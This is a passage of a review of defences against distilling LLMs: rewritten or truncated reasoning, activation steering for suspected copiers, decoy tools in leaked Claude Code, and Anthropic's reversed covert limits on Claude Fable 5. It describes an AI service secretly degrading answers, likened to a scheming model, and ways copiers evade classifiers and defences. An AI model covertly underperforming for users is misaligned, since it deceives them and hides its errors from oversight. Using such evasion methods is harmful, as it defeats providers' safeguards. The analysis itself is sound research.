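The idea comes from cognitive load theory in education research, according to which teachers should spare pupils unnecessary mental effort. Li and colleagues instead add unnecessary effort for the student model. A theory about human working memory may not apply to gradient descent, but their experiments removing individual stages do not depend on it. The table gives GSM8K accuracies in percent.

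| Training text | Teacher | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traces | 90.7 | 66.3 | 74.2 |
| Extracted claims, simply joined | 90.7 | 44.3 | 48.3 |
| Claims rewritten as dense prose | 90.7 | 24.5 | 29.0 |
| Claims merged, then rewritten | 90.7 | 19.0 | 11.2 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7 | 28.4 | 38.9 |

Shortening the trace to its main claims, without yet obscuring the language, lowered the students' scores by 22 to 26 points. The full method left three of the four students below 10% on MMLU-Pro, so they probably often failed to give a recognisable answer.

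A ChatGPT model rated how natural the traces were from 1 to 5, using a tenth of each dataset. Scores fell by at most 6.2% with skeleton editing and by 27% to 47% with antidistillation sampling. The model received each trace without the question, so it could not check whether a necessary step was missing.

The published rewrite of the dog problem is in plain, chatty language and contains every multiplication, including 6 × 4 = 24, which the merged claims had left out. The teacher, a reasoning model, seems to have solved the problem again while rewriting. If many traces look like this one, the judge scored the naturalness of much easier text than the prompt asks for, and it is unclear why students learned so little from it.

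Editing roughly doubled the processing time, although on MATH and MMLU-Pro the whole procedure still ran at least 1.85 times as fast as antidistillation sampling. Customers also cannot watch the reasoning appear, because editing starts only after the trace is complete.

### Deleting influential sentences

Hartman and colleagues want the edits to be hard for a copier to notice and filter out. Their method, TARS, deletes some sentences and leaves the others unchanged. It targets "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace.

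TARS decides which sentences to delete partly by looking at the teacher's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Some heads consistently focus on a few earlier sentences. TARS selects 32 such heads and scores each sentence by the attention it receives through them from sentences well after it. It then deletes up to k sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, followed by plans, self-checks and finally other steps, but never the problem statement or the final answer. The score only determines the order within each category, so TARS begins with much the same self-talk that PART removes.

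The teacher's accuracy cannot change, but the protection varies by student and benchmark. With ten deletions per trace, a one-billion-parameter Gemma student reached 11.9% on MATH. Li and colleagues measured 17.8% for the same student and teacher without a defence, though with somewhat different training. Deleting random sentences harmed a Llama student much less than deleting anchors. But the deletions harmed none of the three students on MMLU-Pro, and on MATH they did not meaningfully harm Llama-3.2-1B, whose score was already very low.

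Ten sentences also make up about 22% of an average MATH trace. The table shows how two measures of quality, an overall score and perplexity, change with the number of deletions. Qwen3 8B gave the overall scores, from 1 to 5, based on coherence, fluency and completeness. Perplexity is relative to the original traces.

| Sentences deleted | MATH, score | MATH, perplexity | GSM8K, score | GSM8K, perplexity |
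|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 1.00 | 4.89 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 1.24 | 4.68 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 1.46 | 3.12 | 2.53 |
| 15 | 3.32 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 3.26 |
| 30 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 1.06 | 6.78 |

Five deletions are fairly hard to notice, but fifteen leave little of a short GSM8K solution. TARS is easier to detect by perplexity than antidistillation sampling, whose MATH traces never exceeded 1.07 times the original perplexity. TARS does better on measures of similarity to the original trace, but an imitator doesn't have the original for comparison.

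Hartman and colleagues also prove a limit on how detectable the deletions can be. If each token depends only on the m tokens before it, and every token always has a probability of at least γ, then deleting k separate passages at fixed positions gives

KL(edited ‖ normal) ≤ k · m · ln(1/γ)

The limit grows in proportion to the number of deletions, but it is too loose to reassure an owner. With one deletion, m = 100 and γ = one in a million, the limit is about 1,380. Even a divergence of 10 would mean that an edited trace typically gives odds of more than 20,000 to one in favour of the correct verdict.

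They then tested a copier who asks each question four times and keeps the longest correct answer, hoping to get the least damaged trace. The Gemma student's accuracy stayed at 11.9%, since TARS edits every answer. Under antidistillation sampling, the same strategy raised the student's accuracy from 7.9% to 11.0%. These results come from single training runs, and they did not test a copier who uses a language model to fill in the missing sentences.

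### An independent test

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defence settings without proposing a new method. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its long reasoning mode switched off, so its answers contained ordinary worked solutions. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already follows instructions well. It trained on answers to 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were mathematics, 3,000 programming and 4,000 open-ended.

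Three settings paraphrased the answers with increasing freedom. Three others replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones, one removed the reasoning, and two cut answers short. The mathematics and code scores are percentages, and a language model scored conversation from 1 to 10. Most of the teacher's scores are calculated from the proportional losses that Jiang reports.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, code | Student, conversation | Teacher, mathematics |
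|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 78.4 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 75.4 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 68.4 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |
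| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 75.2 |

Paraphrasing barely affected the student, and the heaviest version gave it a slightly higher mathematics score than no defence. It also introduced errors into the teacher's code, so it harmed customers more than the copier. Only removing the reasoning harmed the student substantially, and only in mathematics. Jiang notes that this left the student worse than it was before distillation, and suggests that training on answers alone had taught it to skip the steps.

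The teacher's score in that row fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which suggests that the defence often removed or damaged the final answers as well as the reasoning. Removing only the reasoning would have left the answers as accurate as before. The student may therefore have been trained on many missing or damaged answers, in which case 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the reasoning alone.

### Why the results disagree

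The kind of rewriting probably explains most of the difference. Jiang's paraphraser had to keep the content correct, so it kept the worked steps in different words. Ma and colleagues and Li and colleagues instructed their rewriters to make the steps hard to follow or leave them out. This explanation fits the finding that extracted claims alone lowered students' scores by over 20 points, and the similarity between rewritten traces and bare answers.

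Jiang concludes that a rewrite that preserves a text's correctness and meaning also preserves its value for training. PART is a partial exception, since reordering the steps lowered the student's score even though most of the information remained.

The choice of model family explains less. Jiang points out that copying between Qwen models may be unusually easy, but the DeepSeek teacher in the rewriting experiments is also built on a Qwen model, and its Qwen student lost more than its Llama students. The closer match between Jiang's paraphraser and student may matter more. The paraphraser was another copy of the student's starting model, so the paraphrases were probably in a style that was easy for the student to learn.

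The training also differed. Ma and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, trained mostly small students on questions from a single benchmark, with a learning rate 2.5 times Jiang's and more adjustable weights. Such training would overwrite more of what a student already knew, so bad traces could do more harm. Jiang's student was more capable, and only 30% of its training prompts were mathematical. Student ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ma and colleagues also harmed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

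Neither they nor Li and colleagues tested programming, where rewriting would probably give the least protection. A customer who asks for a program needs working code, which itself contains the solution. An owner can obscure the explanation around the code, but Jiang's student did not need it.

### What the reader loses

These defences keep the answer but make it harder to check from the trace. In the dog problem, a reader can check the original trace by repeating two multiplications and an addition. The skeleton version contains no calculation to repeat. A reader of the densely worded version first has to work out that "contact multiplicity" means the number of paws each dog has on the ground.

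Deleting sentences like "Wait, I may have the wrong formula" also hides where the model was unsure, and deleting self-checks hides what it verified. TARS removes these sentences first, and PART removes some of them too, so the remaining reasoning looks more direct and confident than the original. A doctor or engineer deciding how far to trust an answer would want to see where the model hesitated.

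When a larger model corrects the teacher's mistakes while rewriting a trace, the result may even support an answer the teacher never reached. The judges used by Ma and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Hartman and colleagues scored how well the traces read, not how faithfully they showed the teacher's reasoning. PART's comparisons with the original come closer to testing faithfulness because they measure how much information survives, but they too concern the trace's content more than the process that produced it.

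Li and colleagues suggest that owners could show the original traces to authorised users and edited ones to everyone else.

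## Altered outputs for suspected distillers only

A selective defence alters outputs only for suspected distillers, rather than for everyone who isn't an authorised user. A detector examines each account or request, and the service gives the teacher's normal answer unless the detector flags that account or request. Honest customers therefore lose nothing unless the detector flags them by mistake.

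Altering outputs only for suspected distillers lets an owner use much stronger alterations. If a defence lowers the teacher's accuracy by 20 points and applies to every request, every customer bears that loss. If it applies only to flagged requests, and the detector wrongly flags one honest request in a thousand, honest customers lose an average of 0.02 points, though the loss falls entirely on the few who are wrongly flagged.

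An owner with a good detector could instead block the requests it flags. Anh Tu Ngo and Anupam Chattopadhyay, who propose a selective defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, argue that a refusal or a ban tips off the copier, who can then open new accounts. A copier who keeps getting plausible answers will keep paying for them, and will discover they are poor training data only after training a student. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume the owner has a detector and did not build one themselves. They suggest it could look for an abnormal number of queries in a short time or an unusual mix of questions.

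### Steering the teacher's style

The defence changes the style of the teacher's reasoning because Lippmann and Yang had earlier found that much of what a student gains from a teacher's reasoning comes from imitating how it is written.

As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which each layer reads and adds to. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the owner adds to the activations to push the text towards some quality. This needs no proxy student and leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. Ngo and Chattopadhyay made a vector for each style with Google's Gemma-3-12B, a teacher with 12 billion weights:

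1. The teacher answers 200 questions normally, half of them from GSM8K and half from ARC, a test of school science.
2. It answers the same questions again, with an instruction to write in the chosen style.
3. The software pairs both sets of answers with the normal prompt, without the style instruction, and records the teacher's activations. It averages them over all the tokens in each answer.
4. It subtracts the average for the normal answer from the average for the styled one, then averages these differences over the 200 questions to get the vector v.

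Because the third step leaves out the style instruction, v captures how the styled text differs from normal text rather than the presence of an instruction. The whole process took less than five minutes for all four styles.

When the detector flags a request, the software changes the activations x of each new token to

x + α · ‖x‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars denote the length of a vector, and α is the perturbation strength. Multiplying by ‖x‖ keeps the push in proportion to the activations, whose size varies greatly between layers and tokens. The experiments steered two layers for each style, with α between 0.03 and 0.10. At α = 0.07, an activation vector of length 200 gets a push of length 14, which turns it by about 4 degrees if the push is at right angles to it.

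The software stops steering after 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the style, so that the teacher can return to normal reasoning. Without this limit, one style made the teacher ramble and never reach an answer.

The table describes the four styles and the published examples of each. The problem in the examples is to find how many diapers a father changes per day if his two children each need five changes and his wife does half of them.

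| Style | Intended effect | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | Informal thinking aloud | Short notes, mostly in lower case, that reach the right answer |
| Distractor | A digression on an unrelated subject before the solution | Vague remarks about "sheer volume of work", then a complete solution in three steps |
| Dead-end | A wrong attempt, a retraction and a correct solution | An informal attempt that already reaches the right answer, then a complete solution in three steps |
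| Jargon | Dense technical vocabulary | A correct calculation in which changing diapers becomes a "diurnal exchange of substrate" |

The Dead-end example contains no dead end, so steering seems to have reproduced the hesitant tone of the styled answers but not their structure. Two of the four examples also end with an ordinary worked solution, which a copier could keep while deleting everything before it.

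For each flagged request, the software uses a secret key and details such as the user's ID and the time to pick a style. Answers to the same question can therefore differ in style, which makes it harder for a distiller to learn one pattern and filter it out.

An owner could also request a style in the teacher's hidden instructions, but a customer's own instructions can override those. Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested this by telling the teacher to use plain, everyday English, which removed jargon produced by an instruction but not jargon produced by steering. The steered example described a wallet as a "sartorial adjunct" for keeping credit cards and then proposed using calculus. Any copier who looked at that trace would know something was wrong.

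### How much the students lost

Four students trained on an equal mix of answers in the four styles. Compared with training on normal answers, this lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 9% to just over 11% for Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and by 6% to 7% for Qwen3-8B, the most capable student. Accuracy on MATH fell by about 6% to 12%, and the effect on two multiple-choice tests was much smaller. These losses are modest, and a student that lost a tenth of its accuracy could still have learned a lot from the teacher.

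Single styles sometimes did far more harm. The Distractor style lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K by as much as 32%, although the teacher itself was more accurate in that style than in any other. Mixing the styles makes the defence less predictable but reduces the effect of the strongest one. But an owner can't just choose the most harmful style, because it varies with the task and the student. Dead-end did the most harm to most students on MATH, while Scratchpad did the most harm to Llama.

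The detector also has to catch most of a copier's requests. Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested this by steering only some of the training answers. Students did about as well with up to half of the answers steered as with none. Their performance dropped markedly only when 75% or more were steered.

Distillers are harder to detect if they spread their requests over many accounts. Techzine reported that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million conversations with Claude through 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 1,150 conversations per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. A detector would have to recognise what the accounts have in common, and this defence would achieve almost nothing if the detector missed half of them.

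Even with perfect detection, a copier can rewrite the altered answers before training on them. The older paraphrasing program DIPPER had not helped the students, but rewriting with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model, undid the defence. It was instructed to keep every fact and calculation, remove irrelevant remarks and write like a careful tutor, with no information about the styles. After this rewriting, the three longer styles (Distractor, Dead-end and Jargon) became easier to learn from than Scratchpad, apparently because their answers contained more detail to keep.

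The rewriter had more weights than the teacher, so it may have added some skill. Someone copying the best commercial model would have to use a rewriter weaker than that model. But removing a digression is much easier than solving the problem. Ngo and Chattopadhyay accept that anyone willing to pay for a capable rewriter can substantially undermine the defence.

### Antidistillation sampling and DOGe on the same teacher

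Ngo and Chattopadhyay also tested two earlier defences on Gemma-3-12B: antidistillation sampling, which steers each token against a proxy student, and DOGe, which retrains the teacher's output layer. They used the strongest settings that did not ruin the teacher's text. The times and lengths in the table come from 20 GSM8K problems, and the scores come from 50, which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged on a scale of 1 to 5.

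| | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Style steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with repetition loops | – | 10.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Answers with no final result | – | 19.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 247 | 512 | 1,465 | 314 |
| Time for 20 problems, in seconds | 200 | 719 | 1,107 | 236 |
| Coherence | – | 3.40 | 4.48 | 3.72 |
| Helpfulness | – | 3.46 | 4.16 | 4.12 |

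Before training the students, the researchers removed answers that looped or had no final result. All three defences then harmed the students by similar amounts. The filter removed far more of the antidistillation answers than of the steered ones, so it probably removed much of what would have harmed a student trained on the unfiltered answers. These results suggest that style steering takes fewer resources and produces fewer broken answers, but they don't show that it protects better.

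The test may also have put antidistillation sampling at a disadvantage. The method needs a proxy whose vocabulary matches the teacher's, but the test used a Gemma teacher and a Qwen proxy, and it is unclear how their vocabularies were matched.

DOGe did worse here than in Li and colleagues' experiments. It generated each token as fast as the undefended teacher, but its answers were almost six times as long because many degenerated into repetition. Without the filter, a student trained on these answers still reached 91%, since the beginning of each answer was usually intact. DOGe nevertheless got the highest coherence score. Ngo and Chattopadhyay suggest that the judge gave more weight to the fluent beginning than to the broken end. This is a reason for caution about model-judged readability in other tests too.

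### The decoy tools in Claude Code

The best evidence that a company has built such a defence comes from an accidental leak. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a routine software release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, Fortune). The company attributed the leak to human error.

alex000kim (2026), a developer who examined the code that day, found a setting for "fake tools". A programming assistant receives a list of tools it may use, such as one for reading a file, with a definition of what each one does. When the setting is on, Claude Code asks Anthropic's server to add definitions of tools that do not exist. Someone who records the traffic to train a student would then collect these definitions along with the real ones, and the student might learn to call tools that it will never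 have. A second developer, jamesheal, in *Anthropic Epic Fail*, quotes the same part of the code, including a comment that gives its purpose as anti-distillation.

A second mechanism in the code lets the server summarise what the assistant writes between tool calls and return only the summary, with a signature from which the server can later restore the original text. Someone recording the traffic would get only the summaries.

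Anthropic's code includes the decoy tools, but that does not show that customers ever received them. The tools depended on a switch that the company could turn on or off remotely, and the leaked code does not show whether it was on. *Undercover mode, decoy tools, and a 3,167-line function*, another developer's account of the leak, lists them among unreleased features. According to alex000kim, the summaries were only for Anthropic's own employees, and neither they nor the decoy tools would have stopped a determined copier for long.

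The leak is not enough to show that several major providers have deployed output perturbation, although Libon and colleagues cite both mechanisms as evidence that they have. Their other example, OpenAI's use of summaries in place of its models' reasoning, is certainly deployed, but it withholds the reasoning rather than perturbing it.

Unlike the other defences, decoy tools add false material to the teacher's input. If the teacher never calls the false tools, its answers may be as good as before. No published experiment has measured whether decoy tools harm a student.

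According to The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*, Anthropic had already announced measures in its products and models to make outputs less useful for illicit training, as part of its response to the copying it reported in February 2026. This description is general and could cover decoy tools, summaries or altered answers.

### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limits

In June 2026, Techzine reported that Claude secretly defends Anthropic's interests. According to the article, when Claude Fable 5 detects a distillation attempt, it conceals how it reached its answer and is deliberately unhelpful. The article cites no source for this, and Anthropic's documents contradict the claim of secrecy.

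Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a system card, a document about the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes the original card's description of hidden limits. When people asked for help developing frontier language models, for example with building training systems, the service would make Fable 5 less effective without telling them. The methods included modified prompts, small adjustments to the weights, and steering vectors, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay also use.

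But these limits applied to people who used Claude to help build a competing model, not to people who collected its answers to train one. According to the same passage, the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts were visible to the user, unlike these limits. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that the launch announcement listed distillation among the areas where a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead and the user would be told. Techzine probably combined two separate safeguards.

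Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but the reaction was fierce. Goldman (2026) collected responses from across the field in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

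Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the release. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers (the programs that decide which requests to flag).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, describes the same treatment for all four subjects, including distillation. In Anthropic's apps, the latest Opus model answers a flagged request and the user sees a notice. By default, developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason and a category, but they can choose to have Opus answer instead.

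Techzine is therefore right that Fable 5 is less helpful to suspected distillers, but Anthropic's stated policy is to disclose this. The documents can't rule out additional, undisclosed measures.

### What the companies reported later in 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extracted from Claude by a factor of 10 to 100. According to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the company had blocked attempts to extract the reasoning, made it harder to probe Claude through proxy networks, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic put the false positive rate below 0.1%. The report does not mention degraded answers.

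The figures come from Anthropic and measure how much reasoning the copiers obtained, not how good their students were. The two can differ because a student can also learn from final answers and summaries, as OpenAI's comparison of two students showed.

OpenAI's November account also concerns protected reasoning. Its main results cover how much exact traces help a student and how often attacks recover hidden reasoning. These results are about withholding text, not degrading the answers a suspected copier receives. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that technology could help solve the problem of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

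This is only weak evidence that neither company degrades outputs. A company that secretly degraded them would have good reason not to disclose it, since a copier who knows about the alterations can look for them. The reaction to Fable 5 does give companies good reason not to start, though.

### Whether an owner should degrade answers covertly

One argument for secrecy is that it sets a copier back more than a ban does. A banned copier loses one account, while one who collects spoiled answers for weeks loses money and training time. Secrecy also denies the copier feedback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, which is mostly critical of Anthropic's policy, describes an attack by the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly rewrites a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it. The attack needs a clear signal at each step, such as a visible notice, and a slightly worse answer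 doesn't provide one.

How much a copier would waste depends on how soon it tests the outputs by training a student on them. Ngo and Chattopadhyay used 7,473 teacher answers in their GSM8K experiments and trained their students on a single graphics processor. A test of that size would cost very little for someone planning 28.8 million conversations, and it would easily reveal a defence that halves a student's accuracy. A 10% loss is harder to notice without a student trained on clean answers for comparison, but it also does the copier less harm.

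Readers of the essay disagreed about whether a copier would notice degraded replies. One expected Chinese developers to learn to recognise them within hours and then treat them as refusals. Another replied that people who have never seen the model's full ability on such work have nothing to compare the replies with. For distillation, the first reader has the better case, because a copier with thousands of accounts can ask the same question from several of them and compare the replies, and some of those accounts will probably have escaped detection.

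The argument against secrecy is mostly about honest customers, who outnumber copiers so heavily that even a very low rate of false positives can affect many of them. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 100,000 come from copiers. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90,000 requests from copiers and 99,900 from honest customers, so more than half of the altered answers would go to honest customers.

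Users who are wrongly flagged can complain, rephrase the question or use another model if the owner tells them. One reader of the essay reported that the visible version of the safeguard had moved him to Opus 4.8 while he was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that he would not have noticed the switch without being told. With covert degradation, such mistakes stay hidden, so the owner has little evidence for correcting the detector. The essay also warns that a company could gradually widen a hidden safeguard without anyone outside noticing.

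Independent evaluators are especially at risk of being mistaken for distillers, since they also send large batches of test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in Fable 5's place, mostly because of science questions. These replacements were visible, so each evaluator could decide how to count them. If they had been hidden, the published scores would have been too low.

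Secrecy also affects people whom the detector never flags. The essayist asked friends who work on AI safety whether their research would trigger Fable 5's hidden limits. Almost none could tell, and they became very reluctant to use the model. So the claim that ordinary users are unharmed holds only while they don't know about the policy. Once they know, anyone whose work resembles the forbidden kind has to doubt every disappointing answer, and this suspicion, which is meant to deter copiers, deters these customers too.

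The essay says that a model that appears to help while holding back resembles a scheming one, which pretends to share its users' goals while pursuing its own. In this case, however, the company chooses the deception, not the model. The author does not accuse Anthropic of wishing people harm, but thinks the company has set a dangerous precedent.

The case for covert degradation is stronger for distillation than for AI research. Collecting millions of answers through fraudulent accounts is more clearly abusive than asking for help with a training system, and fewer honest customers do anything similar. But Anthropic chose visible safeguards for distillation from the start, as it did for cybersecurity and biology, where it sees the greatest danger. The essay raises the question of why the company didn't use hidden safeguards there if they are harder to get around.

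Sending flagged requests to a weaker model limits what a copier can learn, though it doesn't waste the copier's money as altered outputs could. The student trains on unaltered answers from a less capable teacher, Opus 4.8, and a customer flagged by mistake knows which model answered.
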